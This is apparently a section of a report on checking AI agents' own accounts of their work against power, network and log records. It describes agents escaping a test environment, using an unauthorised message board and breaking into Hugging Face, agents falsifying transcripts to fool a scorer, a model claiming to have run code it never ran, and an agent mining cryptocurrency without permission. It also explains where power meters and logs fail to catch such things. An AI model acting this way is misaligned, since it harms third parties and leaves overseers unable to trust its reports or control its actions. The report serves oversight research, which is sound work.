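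When doubt remains, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator switch the chips off while the verifier checks that they stay off. Checking this with a power meter is much easier than using one to identify a job, provided that no other cable supplies the chips. The drawback is that honest operators, as well as dishonest ones, can't use their chips until someone settles the question.

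## When the AI system itself reports what it did

An honest operator with trustworthy meters can still have a false record if its AI agents misreport their work. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and using other software. The operator usually learns what an agent did from the agent's own summary and from a transcript that lists each command and its output, either of which can be wrong. The operator then has much the same problem as an outside verifier checking an operator, except that the agent doesn't normally control the building, the meters or the firewall.

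Researchers have documented several such cases. In the three described here, the problem was detected through network records, account activity or simple questioning, not through measurements of power or heat.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes warning signs. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The table lists the later signs.

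| Date | What drew attention | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for open network connections | Traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | A server that supplies software packages failed under sustained traffic from agents | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
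| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests involving account identities | Investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Login credentials in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

The server failure is the closest thing here to evidence from resource use, because the amount of agent activity caused it. But the server distributes software, and its failure did not show how heavily the AI chips were used. OpenAI's report mentions no evidence from power readings, chip utilisation or bills.

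Hugging Face had found the intrusion separately, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI tools with much of the detection. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief UK, the company combined signals from its security systems, then reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing records. Some of the credentials matched, and the name of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's findings. Even if the agent had falsified its own transcript, Hugging Face's records would have been unaffected.

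### How far to trust the transcripts

The agents did falsify some transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days they spent at OpenAI for METR, the evaluation group. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had falsified the record of a command, sometimes so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways.

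The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents meant to deceive people.

All the falsified commands that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, the command in the transcript should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the output was "SPOOFTEST" and came back immediately. The missing pause is the closest this case comes to physical evidence, since a record that leaves too little time for a command to run must be wrong. But a more careful falsification could include the pause, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have noticed a better one.

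OpenAI gave a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Yet Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate log, but Wijk and colleagues guessed that a scorer would have used transcripts like the ones they received.

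The investigators used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random, looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The board was also an imperfect reference, because agents had gained administrator access to its server before OpenAI copied the contents. They could have edited or deleted messages, though the investigators thought this unlikely.

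Power readings show when a chip was busy, so they can neither support nor contradict a list of actions whose times are unknown. These transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, which would have made them hard to compare with a power trace. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions within the limits on time and computing. The investigators estimated those times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

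The agents' reasoning was better evidence than their recorded actions. Few agents seemed inclined to alter it, and they often stated openly in it that an action was outside the task. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgement with hindsight, and the system would work as well in future only if agents reason just as openly.

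In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read and report on most of the transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these mistakes, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that the model sometimes misled them deliberately. A power meter would not have helped, because an agent uses about as much energy to describe a transcript wrongly as to describe it correctly.

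### Claims of work that never ran

An AI system can also report work that it never did. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an OpenAI model before its release. The model often claimed to have run code for the user, although it had no tool for doing so in those tests. In one conversation, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

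Transluce found the problem by questioning the model, then used other AI models to hold and analyse many more conversations. The testers did not use resource records. They knew the claims were false because they knew which tools the model had.

Checking the list of available tools is a faster and more certain way to test such a claim than looking for missing energy use. In principle, missing energy could also expose the claim, since a program that never ran used no electricity. If a model does have a tool for running code, the operator can look for the command in the tool's log, provided that the model could not falsify the log the way some of the agents in the Hugging Face case did.

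Another approach is to train models to give more honest accounts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. This might reveal misconduct that leaves no trace in resource records. But a confession is another statement by the same model, so the operator would still need an independent way to check how often confessions are accurate.

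### How little energy one agent uses

OpenAI has not published the energy use of the agents in the Hugging Face case, but other published figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to process each token, with about two operations per parameter. Kimpson and colleagues measured about 2.5 pJ for each extra operation in part of a language model, so

energy per token ≈ 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations × 2.5 pJ = 0.5 joules

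Generating text is less efficient than this, so the table uses an assumed value ten times higher, 5 joules per token, and compares the result with a data centre that draws 100 MW.

| Work | Tokens | Energy | Time the data centre takes to use as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence in a report | 40 | 200 joules | 2 millionths of a second |
| One agent's whole run | 10 million | 14 kilowatt-hours | Half a second |
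| Runs by 1,200 agents | 12 billion | 17 megawatt-hours | 10 minutes |

The last row uses the number of agents that took part in the message board, and 10 million tokens is an illustrative length for each run. Ten minutes is about 0.14% of the five days in which most of the activity took place. Even when Enskat and Wiesner fitted a formula to one type of chip doing one known kind of work, its power predictions were off by about 1%, an error large enough to hide the energy used by all 1,200 agents.

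OpenAI would have used most of this energy anyway, because it had started tens of thousands of agents on the test and expected them to use its chips. The misconduct mainly changed what the agents did with that computing, so a log that correctly listed the chip-hours as a cybersecurity test could have matched the meter.

A false sentence may take no more energy to write than a true one of the same length. An agent that claims to have run a test without running it uses less energy than one that runs it.

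Measuring closer to the hardware can reveal much smaller computations. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes how Paul Kocher and colleagues inferred secret keys from the power consumption of cryptographic devices. But those devices were doing a narrow, known calculation. A chip running a language model may answer many requests at once, so its total power does not show how much each agent used. An agent's commands may also run on a different machine, where a meter on the AI chip would not register them.

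### Mining during a training run

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to detect from physical measurements because it keeps hardware busy for long periods. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent that, during training and without being asked, mined cryptocurrency on the team's GPUs and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

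The first evidence came from network traffic. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with system telemetry and the training records, and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

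The logs accurately recorded the commands the agent had issued. The firewall gave the team both a reason to check the logs and the times to look at.

The contribution of other resource records is less clear. *Let It Flow* does not specify what the system telemetry measured. It says the mining took computing away from training and raised costs, but gives no figures for chip-hours, electricity or money. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a power meter would have shown the mining. Apparently neither the bill nor GPU use had attracted attention before the firewall did.

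Research on cryptojacking, which is mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer without permission, suggests that physical signals can help check an AI system's report. *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) describes tests of four websites that mined in the visitor's browser. Mining took 10 to 20 times as much processing power as loading the same sites with the mining code disabled, and it drained batteries faster. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) reviews detectors that use processor, memory and disk readings to identify this extra work. It also describes work by Gangwal and Conti, who used the magnetic field around the processor instead.

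The same review lists as drawbacks that reading a computer's performance counters requires administrator privileges and that detectors still need to get better at resisting disguise. An honest operator has those privileges on its own machines, but an agent may acquire them too. In the Hugging Face case, agents gained full control of a virtual machine on 9 July and of an underlying server ten days later. Agents with that control could tamper with readings that pass through the machine's software, but not with those from a separate meter.

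Mining is also harder to notice in a data centre than on an ordinary computer showing a web page. If an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kW, a month of mining uses about 720 kilowatt-hours, roughly 50 times the agent's run in the table. But at a site with 100,000 of these chips, one chip would account for only a hundred-thousandth of the load, so the evidence would have to come from measurements near that chip.

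Even there, the chip may already be busy. In Alibaba's training system, the same GPUs can switch between generating an agent's attempts at a task and training on the results, and some are underused while the longest attempts finish. Their power draw therefore varies during permitted work. Mining that displaced training on a busy chip might change the average very little, though the pattern over time could still reveal it. Kimpson's signature check reliably flagged undeclared work unrelated to AI, but the permitted work in that experiment was much steadier than this kind of training.
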